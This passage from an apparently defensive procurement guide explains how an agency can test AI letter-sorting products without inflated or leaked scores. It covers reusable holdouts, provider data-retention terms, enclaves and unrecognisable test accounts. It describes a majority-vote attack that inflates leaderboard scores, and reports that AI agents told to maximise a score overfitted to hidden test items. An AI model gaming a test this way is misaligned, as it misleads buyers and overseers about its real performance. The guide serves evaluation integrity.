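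Turning down the model's randomness setting just for the test is also a mistake. Miller shows that this can change the score and even make it less precise.

Buyers should check how others calculated the margins of error they report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

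### Keeping the best of many attempts

Suppose a bidder submits 20 versions of its product, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and asks the agency to count only the best score. On 200 letters, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The bidder can therefore expect a score of about 85% without improving the product.

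This inflation of 5.3 points grows slowly with the number of versions tried. It would be 3.3 points with five versions and 7.1 with 100. A test set of 1,000 letters would reduce the inflation from 20 versions to 2.4 points. Versions of one product usually share many errors, which also reduces the inflation. If their results have a correlation of 0.75, the original 5.3 points falls by half, to 2.6.

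The agency can inflate a score in the same way when it picks the bidder with the highest score. If four bidders with equally good products each submit once, the highest score will be nearly 3 points too high on average. The agency should expect the winning product to do slightly worse in use than it did in the test.

A vendor can gain more by learning from its earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no skill at the task. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits the majority vote among them. Each set kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 100 random submissions on 200 letters would raise the reported score from 50% to about 65%, but the product would still do no better than chance on any other letter.

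Honest developers can drift in this direction when they keep whichever change raised the score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition using Higgs boson data. One team openly adjusted its settings to improve its score on the public leaderboard. It ranked first there but eighth on the data the organisers had kept back.

### The reusable holdout

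Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to answer many requests for scores without letting the test wear out so fast. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, gives away information about the hidden data only when it has to. The agency could apply it like this:

1. The agency gives bidders a set of practice letters with answers and keeps its private letters back.
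2. When a bidder submits a version, the agency scores it on both sets.
3. If the two scores are within about 4 points of each other, the agency reports only the practice score, which the bidder could have calculated itself. The agency varies the 4-point limit slightly at random.
4. If the scores are further apart, the agency reports the private score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
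5. When the budget runs out, the agency stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the product's true accuracy until the budget runs out, no matter how the bidder uses earlier answers. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the private set, as long as few of them do much better on the practice letters than on new ones.

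An experiment with random data, on which no method could truly do better than 50%, showed the danger of reusing a holdout. An analyst picked 500 of 10,000 meaningless measurements because they seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout. When the analyst combined them and scored the result on the same 10,000 holdout examples, the accuracy appeared to be 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported figure was off by no more than about 4 points.

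The guarantee requires far more data than a buyer has. For 20 submissions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 million letters. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and they used much looser ones in their experiment. Buchsbaum and colleagues adapted the method for buyers by adding noise to the score and reporting only "pass" or "fail". In their version, n items can test roughly n² products, but the formula requires about six million items to distinguish products 10 points above the threshold from those 10 points below it.

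### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler and needs no practice letters. The agency fixes a step, such as 3 points. If a submission beats the best published score by more than the step, the agency publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. If a bidder's versions score 78%, 80% and 82%, the agency publishes 78%, 78% and 81%. The bidder never learns that its second version did slightly better, so it can't build on a difference that may have been luck.

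The Ladder guarantees only that the published figure is close to the true accuracy of the best version so far. The possible error grows very slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of that number. But for 20 submissions on 200 letters, the proven limit on the error exceeds 50 percentage points whatever the step size, so the guarantee is useless to the agency.

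Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the step automatically, as the standard error of the letter-by-letter difference between the new submission and the previous best. For C and D, this would be 2.9 points. When they tested it against their majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels, its scores were only slightly biased, while the ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

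Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder that matter to buyers. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that it can overfit severely when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A vendor that bids directly and through two resellers would have three accounts.

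Reporting several scores at once also weakens the protection, because a submission can then set a record in more ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four collections of language-model tests with a method similar to the majority vote. The attack succeeded if it produced a submission that ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones. On average, it succeeded in 49% of trials when they could see only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when they could see scores by task for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. They used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any buyer would allow, but the comparison is a reason not to give bidders separate scores for typed, handwritten and mixed letters.

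### Counting what the answers could reveal

The agency can get usable numbers from a cruder argument. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves. The tester reports only "accept" or "reject" and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

Suppose the agency allows three submissions and answers only "pass" or "fail". The bidder might submit any of seven versions: one first version, two possible second versions (one for each answer) and four possible third versions. If the agency divides its 5% error among all seven, the margin holds for whichever ones the bidder submits. This table shows the margin for 200 letters at 85% accuracy.

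| Submissions and feedback | Possible versions | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One submission | 1 | 5 points |
| Three, pass or fail | 7 | 7 points |
| Three, exact scores | 40,603 | 12 points |
| Twenty, pass or fail | about 1 million | 14 points |

These are worst cases for one bidder, and they assume the bidder learns about the letters only through the answers. Even so, the agency loses only 2 points of precision by giving three pass-or-fail answers, while it could lose 7 by giving three exact scores.

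Coarse answers needn't stop vendors from improving their products. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models on eight datasets and told them after each attempt only whether it was the best so far. Their models did as well on fresh data as those of agents that saw exact scores. But the hidden sets had at least 5,000 items, so a one-bit answer was much more reliable than it would be with 200 letters.

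### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Reused tests have held up much better than the theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. If entrants had overfitted to the scores visible during a competition, those scores should have been higher than the hidden scores used for the final ranking.

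Across 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within 2 points and fell about equally in both directions, as chance would produce. Any inflation among the top submissions was usually under 1 point, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only a few people.

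*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these results deeply surprising and notes that image-recognition models also kept much the same ranking on new data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives more cause for concern. It shows several competitions with large gaps between visible and secret scores, but it includes some of them because their gaps were the largest, so they can't show how common the problem is.

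One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test. Their agents did overfit when they could read the hidden items and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, they scored more than 10% better on those items than on fresh data. Seeing the items was therefore much more dangerous than seeing scores. A vendor that runs its own servers sees the agency's letters, a problem the next section addresses.

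The Kaggle results don't show that a set of 300 letters is safe to reuse. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and the four largest competitions they examined closely had at least 3,000 in the visible part. But the agency will receive a handful of submissions rather than thousands. For a buyer, the noise in a small test and the habit of keeping the best result are probably bigger problems than gradual overfitting.

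### Rules for reuse

The agency can allow each bidder one scored submission, or at most three, and state the limit in the invitation to bid. Resellers and subsidiaries offering the same product should share one allowance. The agency's own experiments on the test letters count as reuse too.

Bidders should receive only "pass" or "fail" on the test as a whole. The agency can keep exact scores and results by letter type for its own decision. A bidder that needs more help with its product can use practice letters.

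If the agency allows more than one submission, it should keep a final portion of the test set that no product has been tested on. It might use 200 of its 300 letters for the early rounds and save 100, with every kind of letter in both parts. The bidder whose best of 20 versions scored 85% would average 80% on the final 100. Picking the best of 20 doesn't inflate this second score, but its margin of error is about 8 points, so a larger final portion is better if the experts have time to label one. The agency should score only the finalists on this portion, and only once.

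Finally, private test sets need a retirement date. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on the ARC-AGI puzzles, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. By contrast, Buchsbaum and colleagues note that the SAT, a college admission test, used each form on a single date, so seven forms served 1.8 million students in 2017.

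The agency could replace 100 letters a year, so that each is used for three years, and replace the whole set at once if it leaks. Each time it replaces letters, it should run its current product on the old and new ones to check that they are equally hard. After checking the retired letters again for personal data, it can use them as the next year's practice set.

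## How test data leaks and how to protect it

Limits on submissions and feedback restrict what a vendor can learn from its scores, but they don't hide the letters from the vendor, because a hosted product has to receive each letter in full to sort it. People also handle the letters before and after the test, and some of them know the answers.

### From the archive to the vendor's server

A handwritten appeal used in the test can leak through the people who prepare the test. A clerk copies it from the archive and two caseworkers label it. If the agency is short of staff, it may hire a labelling contractor, which may also work for AI developers. A caseworker who is unsure of the answer might paste the letter into a free chatbot. A consultant who helped design the test might be advising one of the bidders.

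When the test begins, the agency sends the letter to a bidder's product. If the bidder has built on another company's model, its software adds instructions and forwards the letter to the cloud host that runs the model. The bidder and the host may each log the letter, and the host may pass a copy to the model's developer. If the product looks things up online, it can send part of the letter to other services. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the platform's Google Search feature stores queries and their context for up to three days, and customers who use it cannot turn this storage off.

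The agency normally keeps the answers, since a product needs only the letter. But a hosted AI grader also needs the rubric and any reference answers. Some developers offer tools that run a whole evaluation, and these receive the answers too. OpenAI keeps data from its evaluation tool until the customer deletes it, even if OpenAI has agreed not to retain that customer's prompts.

After the test, a journalist or a losing bidder could request the letters under a public records law. The agency could also reveal some of them by quoting them in a published report.

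Most of these leaks are possible but have not been documented. Providers do store prompts for weeks, their staff can read some of them, and OpenAI had access by agreement to most of the FrontierMath benchmark. None of this shows that a provider has trained on a customer's test items in breach of its own terms.

### Precautions inside the agency

The agency can store the answers separately from the letters and give access only to the few people who need them. Caseworkers can label the letters on computers that block outside AI tools. Consultants and contractors can declare their other AI clients and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the agency can give each contractor only part of the set. These steps cost little and prevent most careless leaks, but they will not stop someone determined to photograph a screen.

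The agency can publish spare letters from the clerk's original 1,500 as examples. It needs a lawyer's advice about records requests before anyone builds the test. Some records laws exempt exam questions, but these exemptions were often written for licensing or school exams and may not cover a benefits agency's test letters.

### What the main providers' terms allow

For a test on hosted models, the main protection is a contract that bans training on the letters and limits how long anyone may keep them. The large providers' standard terms for paying customers already provide some of this protection. OpenAI has not trained on data from its API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) since March 2023, unless a customer opts in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission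 "and never will". But nearly all providers keep prompts for a while to look for misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring* give those two companies' retention periods. For models it hosts, Microsoft stores prompts for human review only if its monitoring system has flagged them.

| Service | Default retention of prompts | Training on prompts |
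|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most features | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days, or up to 2 years after a flagged violation | Only with permission |
| Google Gemini API, paid | 55 days | Only if the customer shares its logs |
| Microsoft Foundry, including OpenAI models | Samples picked out for possible human review | Only with permission |
| OpenAI's main models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | No |

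These are the terms for 2026, and all of them allow exceptions, for example where the law requires longer storage.

Staff at these companies do not normally read prompts, but automated filters can flag one for review. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers and a log that records each time they access data, which they cannot alter. A claims letter that mentions a threat or self-harm might trigger a filter, so the agency should assume that a reviewer may read a few of its letters.

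The agency could also give permission by accident. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google may use prompts from the free version to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the stricter paid terms also cover free use. Paying customers who share their logs come under the looser terms, and Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* allows the company to train models on those logs. Anthropic keeps the data attached to feedback, even a click on a thumbs-up button, for five years.

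### Zero retention, and hosts that change their terms

Some customers can get zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as a promise not to keep prompts or answers after the model responds. If the provider keeps the promise, nobody can read the test letters later or train on them. The agency has to apply for zero data retention and may have to give up some features to get it. The arrangement also may not cover the model the agency wants to test.

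Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' data retention for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on every platform that offers them. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account.

A developer's exemption from data retention may not apply when another company hosts the model. Google Cloud warns that approval for zero retention on OpenAI's own API does not carry over to OpenAI's models on Google's platform, where the customer has to request it separately. Turning off response storage in a request does not turn on zero retention there either.

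Hosts can also change their terms quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, only if they let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days. For every earlier Claude model, that data had stayed within Amazon's systems. Google Cloud required similar sharing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a later page for Amazon's European cloud, states that Amazon stores the prompts itself and does not share them with model developers. Customers eligible for Anthropic's new system have zero retention there only until the end of December 2026, so an agency that repeated its test in January could face different terms.

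The agency should therefore save a dated copy of the terms on the day of the test. Its contract with the bidder should ban training on the test data, set a date for deleting it, and make the bidder responsible for how its host and the model's developer handle it. AWS also lets a customer set its account to zero retention. This protects against an unnoticed change of terms better than a contract clause, because Bedrock then refuses requests to any model that requires storage.

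### Why the agency cannot check

Microsoft shows approved customers a setting that reads "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off, but the agency would still be relying on Microsoft's word. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as half of a larger problem, in which each side wants to hide information that the other has some reason to want. The tester wants to hide its items but needs to know which version of the model it is testing. The developer wants to hide the model's workings and may want to watch the tester to check that it stays within agreed limits, but doing so can reveal the items.

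Testers usually work through the developer's own API, so they have to trust the developer's assurance that it is not logging their queries. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no existing work on proving cryptographically that an API operator keeps no logs. They add that testers have little bargaining power, because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw. A large buyer with a contract to award has more leverage than a researcher, though a small agency may not have much.

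One objection to this much secrecy is that developers know their models best and could help testers get more out of them. After an audit by the evaluator now called METR, Anthropic said it thought it could have made the audit more effective if it had known METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give testers more access and information instead. The agency can get much of this help by giving bidders practice letters and a description of what the test measures.

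### Keeping the letters in the building

If the agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers with no internet connection, no vendor receives the letters, and only the agency's people can leak them. The agency needs suitable hardware and someone to run it, and cannot test closed models this way.

A vendor could also install a closed product inside the agency's sealed environment, much as face recognition vendors give their algorithms to NIST. The vendor would have to trust the agency with its model, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A firm with its own small letter-sorting model might agree, but a firm that has built on GPT-6.2 could not, because it doesn't have the weights to install. The agency would also need to check the product's log files for test data before sending any to the vendor for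 technical support.

The ARC Prize, the puzzle contest mentioned earlier, uses both a sealed test and an exposed one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a version with 120 private tasks for final scoring and 120 "semi-private" ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that entries for the main prize run on Kaggle without internet access. Commercial models that run only on their developers' servers cannot compete that way, so the organisers send them the semi-private tasks.

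ARC Prize requires zero-retention agreements from all the providers it tests. It still acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. The sealed set is much safer, but there are no scores from it for the leading closed models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which the organisers tested only on the semi-private tasks for this reason.

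The agency will have the same problem if most of its bidders use hosted models. It must eventually reveal its final 100 letters, but if it sends them only to the finalists, the bidders eliminated earlier and their hosts will never see them.

### Using a trusted third party

The agency could pay an independent laboratory to hold the letters and run the test. This keeps the letters away from agency staff who might be careless and gives bidders some assurance that the scoring is fair. But the laboratory could also leak the letters, and it must have no ties to any bidder. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add that relying on a third party makes it harder for others to verify the results.

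Using a laboratory does not by itself solve the logging problem, because if the product runs on the vendor's server, the laboratory has to send the letters there just as the agency would. A laboratory helps most if vendors trust it enough to hand over their models, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing replaces some of this trust in people with trust in hardware. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test could work like this:

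1. The agency and the vendor agree on a program that loads the model, sorts the letters, compares the results with the key and outputs only a score.
2. The vendor or a cloud host starts the program inside an enclave.
3. The chip issues a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program, which would change if anyone altered the code. This step is called attestation.
4. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they approved.
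5. The vendor then sends its encrypted model and the agency sends its encrypted letters, with keys that only the enclave can use.
6. The program releases the score and erases the rest.

This stops the vendor and the host from logging the letters, provided the approved program has no hidden way to save or send them. Someone working for the agency has to understand the code well enough to check. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a hardware flaw could expose everything.

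Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Andrew Trask and others that could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the tester. A buyer only needs to run a benchmark, but a vendor may well refuse to reveal its architecture. The slowdown depends on the chip and the model, so the two sides would have to measure it in a trial with spare letters.

### Secure multi-party computation

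Secure multi-party computation protects data without a special chip. It splits each secret number into random-looking pieces and gives them to different servers. For example, 7 can be split into 52, −20 and −25, which add up to 7. Real systems choose the pieces so that one alone reveals nothing about the original. To add two secret numbers, each server adds its pieces of both numbers, and the three results sum to the answer. Multiplying and comparing take more work because the servers have to exchange messages.

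In a test, the agency would turn each letter into numbers and split them into pieces, and the vendor would do the same with its model. The servers would run the model and the scoring on the pieces, then combine only the pieces of the final score. This would keep the model hidden from the agency and the letters hidden from the vendor.

Buchsbaum and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts a lender's return from 48 facts about a borrower. They used three servers and a protocol that stays secure if one of them cheats. The run took 15.4 seconds, including 13.5 seconds of exchanging messages, and each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others. If each letter required the same time and traffic, a test of 300 letters would take 77 minutes and about 37 gigabytes of traffic per server.

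But the lender's model was tiny, with 32 decision trees of 16 possible outcomes each, or 512 in all, whereas even a small language model contains billions of numbers. Buchsbaum and colleagues report that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. Their experiment therefore suggests that the method is practical for a simple classifier, but not for a language model that reads scanned letters.

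Neither technique guarantees that the vendor has supplied the version it will later sell, and a bidder can still learn from repeated scores.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose another way to hide the text. A language model turns a question into internal numbers before it answers, and a tester could release some of those numbers without the words. A model could produce an answer from them, but a developer could not use them for ordinary training. Models represent text differently, so the numbers would need translating for each one. The method would also fail if someone found a practical way to reconstruct the text. A buyer could not use it with a commercial service that accepts only text and images.

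### FrontierMath and the developer that owned the questions

None of these techniques protects a test that the vendor already has. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions and owned them. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Its promise not to train on the material was only verbal, and when readers of the online forum LessWrong learned this, one replied in the thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* with advice to get the agreement in writing.

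It is well documented that OpenAI had access to the questions, but not that it trained on them. OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. The 50-question holdout was a sensible precaution, since a model that had learned the other 250 questions should do worse on the ones it had not seen. But with scores around 25%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 13 points, so the holdout could reveal heavy training on the questions but not a modest advantage.

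OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Outsiders have had little chance to find such errors because only 12 of the 338 problems are public. Buyers who keep a test secret should likewise expect to do all their own checking.

A benefits agency is unlikely to let a bidder fund its test, but a vendor might offer a free pilot or help with labelling. If the agency accepts, it should use letters from outside the test set.

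### Noticing a leak

A marker string is a unique piece of text, such as a long random number, that a tester puts in every test file. If a later model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on one of those files or a copy. Makers of public benchmarks also use marker strings to help developers filter benchmark files out of their training data.

An obvious marker is a poor choice because it lets the vendor recognize test letters. The agency has already replaced real names and claim numbers with invented ones, and these can serve as hidden markers. It can give each bidder's copy of a letter a different claim number, which would indicate whose copy leaked if the number turned up later. Changing the claim number should not affect which desk gets the letter.

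The agency could later ask a new model which of four claim numbers belongs to an invented claimant. A model that has never seen the letters will be right about 25% of the time. In Singh's LeakScale experiment, training on this kind of arbitrary detail raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the agency would probably notice a gain of 10 points but could easily miss one of 3. A few hundred letters in the training data of a large commercial model might raise accuracy less than Singh's direct training did.

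A clean result does not prove that the letters are safe. Someone may have removed the claim numbers before training, or the model may decline to discuss what looks like personal data. Asking about a marker also exposes it to the provider again, so the agency should use each one only once.

The agency can also use freshly written control items to check whether a leak has raised scores. It labels 100 new letters and compares the product's score on them with its score on the old 300. If the product gets 92% on the old letters and 80% on the new ones, the 95% margin of error on the 12-point gap is 8.4 points. The gap is probably real, but the new letters may simply be harder. The agency can test this by running both sets through an open-weight model that it downloaded before the first test. That copy cannot have trained on the test letters, so if its score also falls by 12 points, a leak is probably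 not the explanation.

ARC Prize published a similar comparison for its public and semi-private tasks. The program that won its 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones, while a newer approach by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. If the semi-private tasks were harder for all programs, Greenblatt's score should have fallen too. The older program had probably benefited from tuning to the public tasks, although which tasks are hard can also depend on the method.

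### How much a small buyer should worry

Training on the test prompts cannot inflate the score from a first test, because the developer trained the model before the agency sent it the letters. The risk begins when the agency tests a later version on the same letters.

The risk that the developer will train on the test letters looks small for a paid service with training turned off. The developer would have to break its own terms, and it would gain very little from a few hundred letters without answers. It is more plausible that staff will permit training by accident, through free accounts or shared logs. This matters most if a caseworker has pasted in a letter and then told the chatbot which desk should receive it.

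A bidder that sells letter-sorting software has much more to gain from the test letters than the model developer does. Its staff could read 300 letters in a day or two, work out most of the answers and adjust the product before the next round. Even a zero-retention policy at the developer would not prevent this, because the developer need not be involved. The buyer can protect the test better by scoring only one submission per bidder, banning bidders in writing from keeping the letters and using a fresh set for the finalists.

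The damage depends on how many letters leak. If a tenth of them leak and the product does 10 points better on those, its overall score rises by 1 point, well within the 4-point margin of error on a 300-letter test. If all of them leak, the score could rise from 78% to 88%, enough for a poor product to pass an acceptance threshold of 85%.

Replacing a third of the letters each year limits that damage at a reasonable cost. A small agency would seldom need an enclave or multi-party computation to protect its scores. It might still want one of these, or an open-weight model run on its own computers, if it could not remove enough personal detail from the letters to send them out safely.

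## Running the comparison and acting on the result

A buyer can test products itself, see them make serious mistakes and approve them anyway. This happened when Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing body, sought bids for AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the doctor's notes. Evaluators tried the products on two simulated appointments. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine of the 20 approved vendors' products made up patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details.

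Ontario's scoring rules allowed inaccurate AI healthcare tools to pass. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reported that the accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of the total score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%. A product could therefore have scored zero on accuracy and still earned 96 points out of 100. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, adds that the process relied heavily on vendors' own claims and required no live demonstrations.

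### Write the pass rule before any run

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommended that future tenders give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy and set minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights. It agreed to set minimum scores, but in its reply mentioned them only as a way to emphasise security and privacy.

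Minimum scores protect a buyer better than weights do. Even if accuracy had counted for 30%, a product with useless notes could have earned 70 points on other criteria. The benefits agency therefore requires a product to score at least 85% overall, with each kind of letter weighted by its share of the post, and at least 80% on each of the three kinds of letter that contain an appeal.

Before testing any product, the agency writes down this rule, the number of runs, how it will treat errors and refusals, and how much weight it will give each kind of mistake. A score on 300 letters can easily be 4 points off, so the agency should also specify in the rule whether a product that scores 84% fails outright or gets a second chance on the reserved letters.

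### Give every bidder the same chance to prepare

The agency tells bidders what the task is and which two codes the product may return. It sends them all the same practice letters, with answers. None of these letters are in the test set.

An unclear answer format can ruin a capable product's score. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) compares eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks. One system, a combination of two GLM models, scored 5 out of 100 on 18 tasks that required software tools. On 17 of them it put its final answer in ordinary sentences, but the scoring program accepted only the bare answer. If the agency's own software could read such answers, its test should accept them too.

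Bidders then get the same two weeks to configure their products, and their settings may differ. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a founder of a benchmarking company recalls in an interview that Google gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples per topic to get a higher MMLU score than GPT-4. A bidder may do something similar here, as long as the agency will get the same settings at the bid price.

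Before it sends any private letters, the agency should test each product on a few invented ones, including a scan as long as any it expects to receive. Stenstrom and colleagues ran ten such checks. The GLM system passed them all but still failed on format, because the format check used a simple request that did not make the system reason at length. The invented letters should therefore be as demanding as the real ones.

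### Test the serving route that will carry the letters

Companies that host the same open-weight model do not all run it the same way. Some store its numbers less precisely to save memory, cap the length of its answers or limit the number of images in a request. Their software may also misread the model's requests to use a tool. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore treat the host and its settings as part of the system being tested. They ran Qwen3.6-27B through three hosts at the same numerical precision.

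| Host | Score out of 100 | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.1 | Rejected a request with 13 images because its limit was four |
| CoreWeave | 62.3 | Stopped at 32,768 tokens of output, despite advertising a maximum of 262,144 |
| Unnamed host | 68.3 | Passed every check |

If the agency sends each page as an image, a host with a four-image limit will reject a six-page appeal, however well the model reads handwriting. The agency could not learn this from the model's name or its public benchmark scores.

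Each host ran the tasks only once, so the table does not show how much of each gap came from the limits. A second comparison found a smaller gap, with Qwen3.8-27B scoring 77.4 through one host and 82.5 through another (95% interval on the gap, 0.1 to 10.6 points). The two runs also used different versions of the testing software, so Stenstrom and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the host alone.

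All three researchers work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and so has an interest in persuading buyers that they can learn little from a model's name. They didn't test any of the company's products, but the company had built the tasks to check its own releases.

A comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), the company whose founders gave the interview, supports their main point. It tested three open-weight models on commercial hosts and on the company's own installation. On a test of tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the company's copy. On hard reasoning questions, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored at most half as much as the company's copy. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the company's copy, so changing hosts does not always affect scores.

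Even on a single host, the model that answers may not be the one the buyer chose. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic filtered prompts to its new model, Fable 5, for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, customers got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

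Claims letters should trigger such filters far less often than science questions, but an appeal from a laboratory worker about chemical exposure might trigger one. The agency should test with the same fallback setting it will use later, and count a refusal as a failure because someone still has to sort the letter.

### Use an account the vendor doesn't recognise

A vendor that knows which account is running the test could give it better service. It could raise the model's reasoning effort, send the letters to a larger model or have staff correct doubtful answers. Suppose a product scores 91% with this help but only 84% for ordinary customers. The agency would expect 900 misrouted letters a week but get 1,600 once it was using the ordinary service.

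Artificial Analysis guards against this with what it calls a mystery shopper policy. When a lab gives the company private access to a model, the company also runs its tests through accounts the lab can't link to it. According to the Latent Space interview, the company tells labs about the policy, and none has objected, because each wants to be sure its rivals can't cheat. The policy is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that any lab has cheated.

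The agency could run 200 spare letters through both its trial account and an ordinary one. Its experts would need to label only the letters on which the two accounts gave different answers. Suppose the accounts differed on 26 letters, and the trial account was right on 20 of them and the ordinary account on six. That is a gap of 7 percentage points, and chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. The agency should run both accounts on the same days, because otherwise an update between the runs could explain the gap.

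The invitation to bid should announce this check and require vendors to permit it, since some providers' terms prohibit benchmarking. Stenstrom and colleagues left their third host unnamed for that reason. The ban on training that covers the trial account should also cover the ordinary account. A vendor with only one benefits agency among its prospects may still recognise the letters. The agency should therefore repeat the check after buying, by mixing letters with known answers into the live post.

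### Run and score without favourites

Each product sorts every letter three times, and the agency averages the results. It alternates between products over the same few days so that a busy afternoon at one host doesn't count against just one bidder.

Staff must not choose for themselves which letters to rerun. If a product gets 30 of 300 letters wrong and a tester reruns only those, one in five might come out right the second time. That would raise the score by 2 percentage points, without checking whether any correct answers would come out wrong on a rerun. In the IB² protocol, whoever decides on a retry can see that a connection dropped or an answer was unreadable, but not whether an answer was correct. A simpler option for the agency is to allow only the automatic retries that its live software would make.

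Letters that still produce no usable answer count as failures in the score. When Stenstrom and colleagues excluded failed responses, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from fifth place to first. The agency should also count these failures separately from wrong answers, because an error message alerts a clerk to sort the letter by hand, while a misrouted appeal may go unnoticed for weeks.

Before the experts grade written summaries, staff remove the product names and shuffle the texts. The experts also review letters where several products agree with each other but not with the answer key. Stenstrom and colleagues forbid changing the answer key after a vendor has responded, which prevents favouritism but leaves known errors in place. The agency can allow corrections if the experts don't know which bidder would gain and it then rescores every product.

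### What outsiders cannot check

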